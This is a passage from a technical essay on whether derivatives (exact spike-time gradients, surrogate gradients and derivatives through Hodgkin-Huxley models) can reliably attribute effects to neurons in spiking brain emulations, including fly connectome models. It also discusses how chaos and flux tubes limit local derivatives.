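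The derivatives are exact, but they don't reliably show what a spike contributes. Nowotny, Turner and Knight (2022), in *Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks*, traced a training failure to this problem. For inputs of one class, following the exact derivatives weakened hidden neurons that supported the correct answer, and the network lost spikes it needed. Suppose, for example, that the quantity being differentiated is the average voltage of a non-spiking output neuron over a long window. A hidden spike raises that average by the same amount whether it arrives early or late, so the derivative with respect to its timing is almost zero, but silencing the hidden neuron would remove the whole contribution. Nowotny and his co-authors avoided the training failure by differentiating a different quantity. Someone explaining a finished emulation can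 do the same only if they can still use the new quantity to answer the original question.

### Neurons whose spikes never vanish midway

The trouble with a LIF neuron is that its voltage can graze the threshold with zero slope. Klos and Memmesheimer avoid this by using a different standard model, the quadratic integrate-and-fire (QIF) neuron. With time measured in membrane time constants, its voltage follows:

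$$\dot V = V(V - 1) + I$$

Without input, a voltage below 1 returns to rest at 0. A voltage above 1 grows at an increasing rate and reaches infinity in a finite time. That moment counts as the spike, and the neuron then restarts from minus infinity. From a starting voltage $V_0$ above 1, the spike comes after $\ln\big(V_0/(V_0-1)\big)$ time constants. This is the formula for the LIF neuron under constant current, with $V_0$ in place of $I$, so here too the spike time grows without limit as $V_0$ falls toward 1.

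In the QIF neuron, the same holds for brief inputs. The voltage is infinitely steep at the spike, so the slope in the denominator is never zero, and an inhibitory input arriving at that moment is too small to matter. Klos and Memmesheimer proved that, when synaptic currents fade gradually, every spike time changes smoothly with the connection strengths and input times. Spikes appear and disappear only at the end of the run, when they can no longer affect anything.

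A silent neuron still lacks a spike time. For training, Klos and Memmesheimer let the neurons continue past the end of the run, with an extra drive, until each has fired often enough. They also differentiate the times of these added spikes, which they call "pseudospikes". This let them train a three-layer network that was almost completely silent at first to recognise handwritten digits with 97.3% accuracy. In an attribution, a pseudospike would describe an imaginary continuation of the run, but it might still be informative, because a neuron that ends the run closer to firing has an earlier pseudospike.

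The argument requires that the voltage always be rising as it nears the threshold. Klos and Memmesheimer expect several other models to qualify, including the exponential integrate-and-fire neuron and a slightly modified Izhikevich neuron, both of which neuroscientists use widely. The LIF neurons in the fly models don't meet this requirement.

Memmesheimer and Klos (2026), in *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes*, measured the practical difference by training QIF and LIF networks to recognise spoken digits. The best QIF networks reached 90.1% accuracy and the best LIF networks 79.2%. The reliability of the exact derivative is more relevant to attribution. The derivative correctly predicted that a training step would reduce the error for 90% of steps in the QIF network, 75% in the best LIF network, and 62% in a LIF network whose output spikes were more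 spread out in time.

These were small networks on a single task, and they were simplified so that each incoming spike made the voltage jump at once instead of raising it gradually. In LIF neurons, such a jump can push the voltage straight over the threshold. The output spike then occurs at the same instant whatever the exact strength of the connection, so the derivative for the connection that triggered it is zero.

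Until recently, exact methods also needed neurons simple enough to have a formula for the next spike time. König, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Training event-based neural networks with exact gradients*, removed that restriction with Eventax, a program that solves a neuron's equations numerically, finds the time of each spike and applies the implicit function theorem there. It accepts any neuron that can be described by differential equations, including one with several dendrites. Neurons that never fire still receive no derivative. In one set of LIF networks with 50 hidden neurons, an average of 14 never fired on any test example, while the QIF networks had at most about one such neuron. Holberg and Salvi (2024), in *Exact Gradients for Stochastic Spiking Neural Networks Driven by Rough Signals*, give conditions under which spike times have exact derivatives even when the neurons are noisy.

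### Detailed neurons and Jaxley

The models so far all detect a spike with a rule and then reset the voltage. Models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type, named after the physiologists who published the first one in 1952, describe the currents that produce the spike. In the original version, the voltage obeys:

$$C\,\dot V = I - g_{Na}\, m^3 h\,(V - E_{Na}) - g_K\, n^4\,(V - E_K) - g_L\,(V - E_L)$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacitance. The three terms after the input $I$ are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each $g$ is a maximal conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current changes direction. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows its own smooth, voltage-dependent equation.

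The Hodgkin-Huxley equations produce a spike as a continuous change in voltage, with no threshold or reset. A rising voltage opens sodium channels, which raise it further, until the sodium gates close and potassium channels bring it back down, all within a millisecond or two. Because the change is continuous, the voltage at every moment has a derivative with respect to every conductance, synapse and input, and ordinary backpropagation can compute it by working back through the steps of the simulation. Jones and Kording (2024), in *Optimization of fully differentiable ODE neurons using gradient descent*, did this for a neuron with six compartments. Backpropagation recovered the neuron's hidden conductances in under four hours on one graphics processor when they stimulated all six compartments, but failed when they stimulated only the cell body.

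In *Jaxley* (*Nature Methods*, 2025), Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues extended the approach to whole networks with a simulator of the same name. They used it to fit single neurons to voltage recordings and a model of a mouse retinal cell to calcium measurements. They also trained 20 connected neurons to judge whether a noisy signal's average was positive or negative, which required derivatives across 500 ms, or 20,000 time steps. The trained network was right in 99.9% of trials.

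Their largest trained network classified handwritten digits with 94.2% accuracy after backpropagation adjusted about 55,000 channel conductances and 51,000 synapses. Its hidden layer had 64 neurons with branching shapes reconstructed from rat hippocampal cells. The group then used derivatives with respect to the input picture, the same derivatives that a saliency map displays, to find a small change that would make the network mistake a 6 for a 4. The network made that mistake when given the altered picture. This is direct evidence that derivatives through detailed spiking neurons can identify inputs that matter, although the simulation lasted only 10 ms.

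Computing the derivatives took between 3 and 20 times as long as the simulation alone. In a separate test, the group built a network of 2,000 detailed neurons and a million synapses. Simulating 200 ms took 21 seconds on one GPU, and computing the derivatives for all 3.2 million conductances took 144 seconds. Estimating the derivatives by changing one conductance at a time and rerunning the model would have taken more than two years. Memory is the main obstacle, since a large model can produce terabytes of intermediate states. Jaxley therefore saves only some of them and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which adds to the running time.

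A model with smooth equations can still have targets that are not differentiable. Deistler and colleagues could not use the spike count because it changes in whole-number steps, so they matched the average and spread of the voltage in two time windows instead. A smooth model can also be very steep. An input slightly too weak to trigger a spike leaves a small bump in the voltage, and a slightly stronger one produces a full spike, so nearly all of the change happens within a narrow range of inputs. Outside that range the derivative is small and can understate the effect of removing an input, as the derivative of a saturated unit can. Derivatives can also become unstable over long simulations.

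### Differentiability as a modelling choice

The threshold and reset of the LIF neuron are computational shortcuts that avoid simulating the spike itself. "Non-differentiable" describes this shortcut, and within a LIF model it applies to spikes and spike counts but not to spike times. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about spiking emulations. We also can't decide whether the smooth or the discontinuous description is right by appealing to the brain, because real ion channels open and close one at a time and partly at random, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are smooth because they average over many channels.

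However, the network of 2,000 detailed neurons has 3.92 million state variables, or nearly 2,000 per neuron if its synapses are included, whereas a LIF neuron needs two. It also has millions of conductances that someone must measure or fit. A connectome supplies the wiring but not these values. Shiu and colleagues could build their fly model from a connectome largely because LIF neurons left them with a single free parameter.

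Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form for the existing fly emulations. Their equations have exact derivatives for when a neuron fires, but no useful ones for whether or how often it fires. Investigators more often ask about whether or how often, and to answer with a backward pass through LIF neurons, they have to replace the missing derivative with an approximation.

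## Surrogate gradients

A surrogate gradient is a smooth substitute for the missing derivative. It leaves the forward run unchanged, including the hard thresholds. In the backward pass, the program uses the slope of a smooth curve, instead of zero, as the sensitivity of a neuron's spike to its voltage. One pass can then score every connection for its effect on a spike count, which exact spike-time derivatives can't do.

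### The substitution

Let $x = U - \vartheta$ be a neuron's voltage relative to its threshold. A common choice of curve is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold:

$$\sigma_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kx}}, \qquad \sigma_k'(x) = k\,\sigma_k(x)\,\big(1 - \sigma_k(x)\big)$$

The number $k$ sets the steepness. When $k$ is large, the slope $\sigma_k'$ is high at the threshold, where it equals $k/4$, and close to zero elsewhere. Many programs instead use the slope of a "fast sigmoid", which needs no exponential:

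$$h_k(x) = \frac{1}{(1 + k|x|)^2}$$

This version equals 1 at the threshold whatever the value of $k$, and it falls off more gradually far from the threshold.

In the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues, a spike that arrives through 100 synapses brings a resting neuron about 62% of the way to its threshold. If we scale voltage so that rest is 0 and the threshold is 1, $x$ peaks at about −0.38. The logistic slope there is 0.56 for $k = 5$ and 0.002 for $k = 25$. The connection therefore gets about 300 times as much credit with $k = 5$ as with $k = 25$, although the true derivative is zero.

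Surrogate gradients pass credit through neurons that didn't fire, which can be useful for attributing a neuron's silence to the inhibition that caused it, something exact spike-time derivatives can't do. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) describes a limit that arises in training, where a connection still gets a zero derivative if the neuron that sends through it never spiked. That zero seems right for explaining a particular run, since a connection that carried no spikes had no effect on the run.

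The height of the curve also affects attribution. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) multiplies the fast-sigmoid slope by $k/2$ so that the area under it is 1, which makes the curve five times as high when $k = 10$. An optimiser that sets a separate step size for each parameter can compensate for this in training, but in attribution the factor applies once for every spiking neuron on a path. It multiplies the score of a path through one neuron by 5 and the score of a path through three by 125, so the choice of convention alone can change which connection ranks first.

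### A helpful direction or a true statement

In training, a gradient only needs to give a direction that usually reduces the error, because later steps can correct a step that makes things worse. Attribution has no later steps to correct its errors, so if it wrongly gives one neuron a score of 3 and another a score of 1, the resulting description of the model stays wrong.

Successful training therefore doesn't identify a single correct surrogate. *mlx-snn* (2026), which describes a software library for spiking networks, reports that a network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 93.65% accuracy using the fast sigmoid and 92.44% using an arctangent curve. A third surrogate with a very narrow window reached only 46.28%, so not every surrogate works well. But the two good surrogates would give different attributions for the same network, and their accuracies are no reason to trust one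 attribution over the other.

The reset raises a similar problem, because an input that causes an early spike may delay or prevent a later one. Most simulators leave this effect out of the backward pass because this tends to help training. Gygax and Zenke found that keeping it made no difference to performance, provided the surrogate was suitably scaled. But an explanation of the neuron's spike count that ignored the reset would omit a real cause.

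Researchers mostly optimise surrogates for training. *A2SG* (Kang, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the width of the surrogate curve to make gradients more consistent across neurons and time steps. It also makes the curve lopsided, so that a neuron slightly above its threshold gets more credit than one equally far below. This improves accuracy on several image tasks, but the procedure doesn't check whether the neurons that get more credit have a larger effect.

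An earlier method called Dspike comes closer to such a check because it ties the surrogate to measured effects. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), it estimates the first layer's gradient by changing the weights slightly and recomputing the error. It then picks, from three candidate shapes, the surrogate whose gradient points in the most similar direction. However, Kang and colleagues say the amount of computation limits its use in larger networks, and a shape that fits one layer may not fit the others.

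### Neurons that fire at random

Surrogate gradients have a firmer basis when neurons are noisy. In a neuron with escape noise, the voltage determines only the probability of a spike, so the neuron sometimes fires below its threshold and sometimes stays silent above it. If the probability in each time step follows the logistic curve, then:

$$P(S = 1) = \sigma_k(U - \vartheta), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[S]}{dU} = \sigma_k'(U - \vartheta)$$

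The average output of such a neuron is a smooth function of its voltage, and the derivative of that function is the logistic surrogate with the same $k$, so the surrogate is exact for a single neuron. A neuron at 62% of its threshold with $k = 5$ has a 13% chance of firing, and raising its voltage by 1% of the threshold raises that chance by about 0.6 percentage points.

This doesn't carry over directly to several layers. Each layer's output depends on which spikes the previous layer happened to send, so the derivative of the network's average output is not the product of the derivatives of each neuron's average output. Gygax and Zenke use stochastic automatic differentiation, a way to differentiate programs that make random yes-or-no choices. The method runs the network once, records the spikes, and takes the derivative of each neuron's average output given the spikes it received. Multiplying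 these derivatives backwards along each path gives exactly the surrogate gradient, as long as the surrogate's curve matches the escape noise.

The resulting estimate is principled but biased. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B with strength 1, B has a threshold of 0.5, and $k = 5$. B fires with probability 0.92 if A has spiked and 0.08 if it hasn't, so A's spike raises the probability by 0.85. The surrogate instead uses the slope of the curve at B's actual voltage, which is 0.35 in both cases. Averaging over more runs doesn't reduce the bias, because every run gives 0.35.

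*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi, 2025) gives conditions under which this bias disappears. These include that each neuron's firing probability is a sum of separate contributions from its inputs, and that the quantity being differentiated is linear in the output spikes. A spike count is linear in the output spikes, but neurons with a threshold meet the condition on firing probability only approximately, while their voltages stay in a range where the probability curve is nearly straight. Walker and colleagues note that the bias compounds with depth. They also describe more accurate estimators, but one needs two forward passes per neuron, which gives up the main advantage of backpropagation.

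Real neurons vary from trial to trial, and Gygax and Zenke point out that biological data could constrain the escape-noise curve. That would settle the value of $k$, which is otherwise arbitrary. But the neurons in existing fly models have fixed thresholds, and adding noise could change what the models do. A network that Gygax and Zenke trained without noise performed poorly when they switched noise on. An investigator who added noise to a fly emulation to justify the surrogate might therefore end up explaining a different model.

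### Scores with the wrong sign

In a network with hard thresholds, the true derivative is almost always zero, so it has no sign to compare with the surrogate's. Gygax and Zenke got around this by using a small network with smooth but steep curves, where a true derivative exists, and replacing its slopes with those of a flatter curve in the backward pass. An input $x = 1$ passes through a unit $g$ to two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which both feed the output $y$:

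$$g = \sigma_{100}(w x), \quad h_1 = \sigma_{100}(v_1 g), \quad h_2 = \sigma_{100}(v_2 g), \quad y = \sigma_{100}(u_1 h_1 + u_2 h_2)$$

The weights are $w = 0$, $v_1 = 0.05$, $v_2 = 0.1$, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$. The question is whether raising $w$ raises or lowers $y$. All other factors in the derivative are positive, so the answer depends on the sign of:

$$D_k = u_1 v_1\, s_k(v_1 g) + u_2 v_2\, s_k(v_2 g), \qquad s_k(z) = \sigma_k(z)\big(1 - \sigma_k(z)\big)$$

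With $w = 0$, $g$ is 0.5. The true slope of 100 and a surrogate slope of 25 then give:

$$D_{100} = 0.05 \times 0.0701 - 0.1 \times 0.0066 = +0.0028$$

$$D_{25} = 0.05 \times 0.2271 - 0.1 \times 0.1731 = -0.0060$$

Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.01 raises $y$ from 0.001 to 0.079, so the surrogate gradient has the wrong sign. The path through $h_2$ has the stronger connection, but $h_2$ is so close to its maximum that it barely responds. The flatter curve overstates this response and so gives too much weight to the negative path.

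The same thing can happen with real spikes. Suppose all neurons have a threshold of 1 and neuron A sends a spike to neurons B and C. B receives 0.8 from other neurons and 0.3 from A, while C receives 1.2 from others and 0.6 from A. B excites a motor neuron and C inhibits it equally strongly. Silencing A stops B from firing, but C fires anyway, so A's real effect on the motor neuron is excitatory. The sign of the surrogate score is the sign of:

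$$0.3\,\sigma_k'(0.1) - 0.6\,\sigma_k'(0.8)$$

This is +0.30 for $k = 5$ and −0.02 for $k = 2$, so whether A appears to excite or inhibit the motor neuron depends on $k$, a setting unrelated to the fly.

### Scores that do not add up

A gradient adds up to zero around any closed loop, because the function returns to its starting value. Gygax and Zenke tested whether surrogate gradients do the same by moving the weights of their example network around a circle and adding up the surrogate derivatives along the way. The total was not zero, and it settled on a definite value as the steps got smaller, which ruled out numerical error. The true derivatives of the smooth network did add up to zero.

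The surrogate is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any function. Some recent descriptions are inaccurate on this point. For example, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the backward pass as computing the gradient of a smoothed system. A fully smoothed network would have a gradient, but its neurons would also send each other smooth signals in the forward run. Surrogate methods combine smooth slopes with hard spikes, and no single network has both.

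This undermines integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the target only because they integrate a true gradient. Consider a single unit that outputs 1 when its input is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. As the input moves from 0 to 1, the output changes by 1. With a logistic surrogate and $k = 5$, the score is:

$$\int_0^1 \sigma_5'(x - 0.5)\,dx = \sigma_5(0.5) - \sigma_5(-0.5) = 0.85$$

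The missing 0.15 lies in the tails of the curve, beyond the ends of the path. A steeper curve has smaller tails, so at $k = 25$ the score is almost exactly 1.

Now let this unit's output $S_1$ feed a second unit of the same kind, through a connection of strength 1. The final output still changes from 0 to 1, but the score becomes:

$$\int_0^1 \sigma_5'\big(S_1(x) - 0.5\big)\;\sigma_5'(x - 0.5)\,dx = 0.35 \times 0.85 = 0.30$$

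The input to the first unit moves gradually through the threshold, so the integral includes the peak of the curve. The input to the second unit is a spike, which jumps from 0 to 1. It is always 0.5 away from the threshold, where the slope is only 0.35. Each further unit in the chain multiplies the score by the same factor. The sums for different slopes, as a fraction of the true change, are:

| Slope $k$ | One unit | Two in series | Three in series |
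|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | about 0.00000001 |

The surrogate slope that makes attribution nearly complete for a single unit loses almost all of it for the pair. No slope fixes this, and the best one, about 4, gives 0.32.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not solve this. Suppose the target is the sum of two outputs, and one input reaches its output through one unit while another reaches its output through two. Both inputs change the target by 1, but at $k = 5$ they score 0.85 and 0.30, so the input further from the target looks much less important. Scores can also be too high. If the connection between the two units has a strength of 0.55 instead of 1, the second unit is just above its threshold, and at $k = 25$ the scores sum to 1.19.

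The total also depends on the path. Suppose two inputs each feed a separate unit with a threshold of 0.5, and both units feed an output unit that reaches its threshold of 1.5 only when both spike. With $k = 5$, raising both inputs together from 0 to 1 gives a total of 0.30, and raising one after the other gives 0.45. For a true gradient, both totals would equal the change in the output, which is 1. Going out along one path and back along the other therefore gives a nonzero total, as in Gygax and Zenke's loop.

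In larger networks, the error depends on how many spiking neurons the paths cross and how close those neurons are to threshold. The error can be modest. In *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026), integrated gradients on one set of internal signals missed the output change by 6.5% with spiking neurons and about 0.01% without them.

### Misalignment with depth

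Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, measured how much the slope affects the gradient in networks with four layers of 64 neurons. They computed fast-sigmoid gradients for $k$ from 1 to 100. Deeper layers have no true gradient, so they compared each gradient with that of the steepest surrogate. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over 100 runs, the similarity for shallow slopes fell towards 0 in deeper layers, where they describe the weight updates as essentially random.

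The reference is questionable because a steep surrogate can lose nearly all of an effect that passes through two neurons. Low similarity shows that the two surrogates give different results, but not which is closer to the effect of silencing a neuron. Still, an investigator could reasonably have chosen either slope, and the two choices would have led to unrelated conclusions about the same layer.

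Poor alignment did not stop the networks from learning. In supervised training, the slope made little difference. When the networks learned by trial and error to control a small drone, shallow slopes or slopes that changed during training roughly doubled performance, apparently because the noisy updates led to more varied behaviour. A spiking controller trained with a changing slope then flew a real drone in circles, squares and figures of eight. The noise in the updates is of no use, however, for explaining why the finished controller made a particular turn.

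### Fitting a whole fly brain

The best argument for surrogate gradients is that they work at the scale of a whole small brain. Ordinary backpropagation would have to store billions of numbers for each simulated second of a fly model. BrainTrace, a system for training spiking networks, avoids this by learning online. It keeps a running record of each connection's recent influence and updates the gradient at every step, so it never has to work backward through the simulation.

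The memory required doesn't depend on the length of the run. A full record for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need an entry for each of its million connections. BrainTrace splits the record into one part for the inputs and one for the outputs, which takes about 2,000 entries, so memory grows linearly with the number of neurons. Because 2,000 entries can't represent a million independent histories, the split adds another approximation to the gradient besides the surrogate. Even with linear growth, an emulation of a human brain would need a lot of memory.

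In 2026, the system's developers used it to fit a spiking model of the whole fly brain, wired according to the FlyWire connectome, to brain activity. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the result as a model of resting-state activity in brain regions and of functional connectivity between regions (how closely their activity rises and falls together). The model reproduced the activity of regions, which is a much weaker match than reproducing the activity of individual neurons, because many different patterns of spikes within a region can produce the same regional signal.

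Earlier work suggests that surrogate training can also produce realistic details. In *A Differentiable Approach to Multi-scale Brain Modeling* (2024), Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained a network of hundreds of excitatory and inhibitory neurons to count cues on the left and right, remember the totals through a delay, and report which side had more. After training, the network's connection strengths were distributed similarly to those measured in real brains.

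Neither result shows that a surrogate gradient gives correct attributions. A fit tests the forward run, which doesn't use the surrogate. The optimiser takes many steps, so the fit can end up good even if the gradient had the wrong sign for many connections along the way. An attribution relies on a single gradient, or a few along a path, and a comparison with regional activity doesn't test any of its scores.

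A good fit doesn't show that the model works as the animal does. Cho and colleagues took a fly connectome with 166,700 neurons and trained one number for each of its 25.6 million connections, using smooth units instead of spiking ones. The network learned to add whole numbers with sums up to 100 and got 92.77% of unseen problems right. Versions with shuffled connections averaged 67.93%, so the fly's wiring helped. But flies don't do arithmetic, so gradient training can evidently find connection strengths that produce a behaviour the animal never had. It could also find strengths that match recorded activity through a different mechanism from the animal's.

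Surrogate scores could still be useful for choosing which neurons to silence in a follow-up experiment. The experiment would reveal which scores are too high, because silencing those neurons would have little effect, but it would miss neurons with scores that are too low, because the investigator would never test them. In the chain of two units with $k = 25$, the input that completely controls the output gets a score of 0.0001 and would probably not be chosen. A gentler slope makes such omissions less likely, but it also gives more credit to neurons that are far from their thresholds, which is how the wrong signs arose.

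## Sensitivity, noise and the limits of local derivatives

Surrogate gradients can be wrong because they are approximations, but even an exact derivative can mislead. It describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, and silencing a neuron is a large one. In systems that amplify small disturbances, as many spiking networks do, the derivative can be a very poor guide to the effect of silencing.

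Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, use a simple function to illustrate a related problem. Its graph is a wide bowl with ripples on its surface:

$$l(x) = 0.1\,\sin\!\left(\frac{xw}{\pi}\right) + \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^2 + 0.1$$

$w$ sets how fine the ripples are. If $w$ is 1,000, each ripple is about 0.02 wide and the slope can be as steep as 32 in either direction. But moving $x$ from 5 to 6 raises the bowl by only 0.11, and the ripples can add or subtract at most 0.2, so the slope at 5, though correct, is almost no help in predicting the value at 6.

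### Chaos and exploding derivatives

A simulation that runs for many steps can produce ripples like these even if each step is smooth. Let $s_t$ be the complete state of the simulation at step $t$. The derivative of the final state with respect to the initial state is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_0} = J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_1, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}$$

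Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix of local sensitivities between one step and the next. Over 100 steps, a disturbance grows about 14,000-fold if every factor multiplies it by 1.1, and shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if every factor multiplies it by 0.9.

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of this product:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \big\| J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 \big\|$$

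A system is chaotic if its state stays within bounds but $\lambda$ is positive, so that tiny differences grow roughly as $e^{\lambda T}$. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) defines the Lyapunov time as $1/\lambda$, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7).

The rule $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$ is a standard example. A value that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, and $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, so the derivative typically doubles at each step and is around a billion after 30 steps. Multiplying that derivative by a change of one millionth in the starting value gives a change of about 1,000 in the result, which can't actually change by more than 1. The average of $x$ over a long run is 0.5 for almost every starting value, but the derivative of that average with respect to the starting value still explodes as the run gets longer. *OGF* (2025), a paper on turbulent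 flows, describes the same problem for a model's parameters: in a chaotic system, the derivative of a long-run average is not the limit of the derivatives of averages over longer and longer runs.

Metz and colleagues studied a simulated walking robot whose controller acted partly at random. The robot's average reward over many random seeds changed smoothly with the controller's parameters, but the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Training with gradients from all 400 steps never produced a useful controller. Limiting the size of the gradients didn't help. Cutting the backward pass into shorter stretches helped, but only for a narrow range of lengths. This remedy is unsuitable for many attributions because it removes the influence of earlier events, which may be what the investigator wants to measure.

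Later work shows that the problem is hard to avoid. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) finds that the growth comes from the dynamics and doesn't depend on the numerical solver. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) reports that gradients have been proven to always diverge in recurrent networks that produce chaos, whatever their architecture. Engineers can choose a network that isn't chaotic, but *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) points out that many such fixes allow only steady states or simple cycles. Applying one to a chaotic emulation would change the model being explained.

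Some mathematicians instead compute the linear response, which is the derivative of an averaged quantity. *Optimal Response for Hyperbolic Systems by the fast adjoint response method* (2025) does this by tracking two vectors for each unstable direction, a direction in which disturbances grow. This is efficient when there are few such directions. However, *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) reports that a measure of total chaos grows in proportion to the number of neurons in large spiking networks, which suggests that the number of unstable directions does too. The method also assumes smooth dynamics, which LIF networks lack.

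### One spike more or less

Real brains also amplify small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the whisker cortex of living rats and found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They estimated that this amplification causes random voltage variations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, whatever the stimulus. For comparison, a resting neuron in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire.

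In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) followed the effect of one spike through a model of a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with long-range connections based on scans of a human brain. They switched off all noise, ran the model twice from the same state, and added a single spike to one run. On average, the total electrical activity of the two runs differed by one standard deviation after 400 milliseconds, and eventually the activity of every neuron had changed. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference.

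Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret this result. Individual spikes might be too volatile to matter, or every spike might help determine what the brain does next. Either way, if the target is the exact pattern of spikes half a second later, attribution scores couldn't distinguish important neurons from unimportant ones, because silencing almost any active neuron would change that pattern completely.

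Sensory input can make a network's activity more repeatable. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) used a detailed model of 31,346 neurons in rat cortex. Without a stimulus, a current pulse that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds made two otherwise identical runs diverge. But when the model received spike trains recorded from the thalamus, which relays signals from the whiskers, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in every run, even though thalamic connections made up at most 7% of the connections onto neurons in the layers concerned. Fly emulations may not be similarly chaotic. Those based on Shiu and colleagues' model are silent without input, so they may be easier to predict than a cortex model that sustains its own activity.

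### Infinitesimal and finite changes

The derivative is too large in the examples so far, but it can also be too small, as *Reservoirs of Stability* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2011) showed with simulated networks of up to 100,000 LIF neurons. The neurons inhibited one another and received a constant excitatory current. They fired irregularly, but the networks were stable to tiny disturbances. Every Lyapunov exponent was negative, except the zero exponent for shifting the whole run in time. In densely connected networks, tiny disturbances decayed about as fast as the voltage of an isolated neuron, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. At that rate, about 1/22,000 of a disturbance is left after 100 milliseconds.

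Monteforte and Wolf then removed a single spike. The neurons that it would have inhibited fired a little more, which inhibited others, and the average firing rate recovered almost at once. In total, the network produced about one extra spike to replace the missing one. But the detailed state of the network diverged exponentially from the state it would have had with the spike, at a rate of about $0.9K\nu$, where $K$ is the number of inputs per neuron and $\nu$ is the average firing rate. With 1,000 inputs per neuron and 10 spikes per second, the difference grows by a factor of $e$ every 0.11 milliseconds.

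Both results are correct. Around each run is a narrow region of similar states, which Monteforte and Wolf call a flux tube. A disturbance that stays inside the tube dies out, while one that leaves it puts the network on a different course. They found that a disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ causes the runs to separate with probability:

$$P(\varepsilon) = 1 - e^{-\varepsilon/\varepsilon_{ft}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ft} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{KN}\,\nu}$$

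Here $N$ is the number of neurons and $\varepsilon_{ft}$ is the typical radius of a tube. *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) locates the tube boundaries at collisions between spikes. The inhibition that Klos and Memmesheimer describe, which cancels a spike if the inhibition arrives slightly earlier, may be one such case. A derivative describes only the inside of the tube, even when the boundary is very close.

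The tubes also get narrower as networks grow. If the formula held from a fly brain of 139,000 neurons to a human brain of 86 billion, with the same firing rate and number of inputs per neuron, the tubes would be almost 800 times narrower in the human brain. This is a long extrapolation from random networks without excitatory connections, but it suggests that exact derivatives would apply to a smaller range of changes in a larger brain.

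The choice of neuron model affects how the derivative fails. Engelken and colleagues varied how sharply a neuron's voltage rises at the start of a spike, while leaving its behaviour below the threshold almost unchanged. Networks with gradual spikes were chaotic, with many neurons contributing to the instability at any moment. With sharper spikes, the instability occurred only in short bursts in a few neurons, and beyond a critical sharpness the inhibitory networks became stable. Networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the spikes were.

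The quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron is at the gradual end of this range. Its spike times change smoothly with its connection strengths, but chaos can make the derivatives explode over a long run. The LIF neuron, with its instantaneous spike, is at the other end. Its derivatives can stay small while a single missing spike changes everything that follows. Computation isn't the main obstacle here, since *SparseProp* (Engelken, 2023) describes exact simulation and backpropagation in which the computation per spike grows only with the logarithm of network size.

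### Rates, choices and the objection from timing

The firing statistics in Engelken and colleagues' networks barely changed with the sharpness of the spikes, even as the networks went from chaotic to stable. In Monteforte and Wolf's networks, removing a spike scrambled the later spike pattern but hardly affected the average rate. An attribution is therefore more likely to be informative if it targets a rate, a choice or the probability of an outcome rather than an exact spike train. An investigator could ask, for example, how silencing a neuron changes the probability that an emulated fly turns left within 200 milliseconds. As *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) notes, simulation can still reveal the probabilities of outcomes when chaos makes a single run unpredictable.

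Short windows also help, because a small disturbance typically grows about sevenfold over two Lyapunov times but almost 500 million-fold over 20. Averaging over noisy runs can make a target smooth enough to have a useful derivative, but backpropagation may still be a bad way to compute it. Metz and colleagues point out that the number of gradient samples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Estimates that only perturb the parameters and compare the results can then be more accurate, although they become less efficient as the number of parameters grows.

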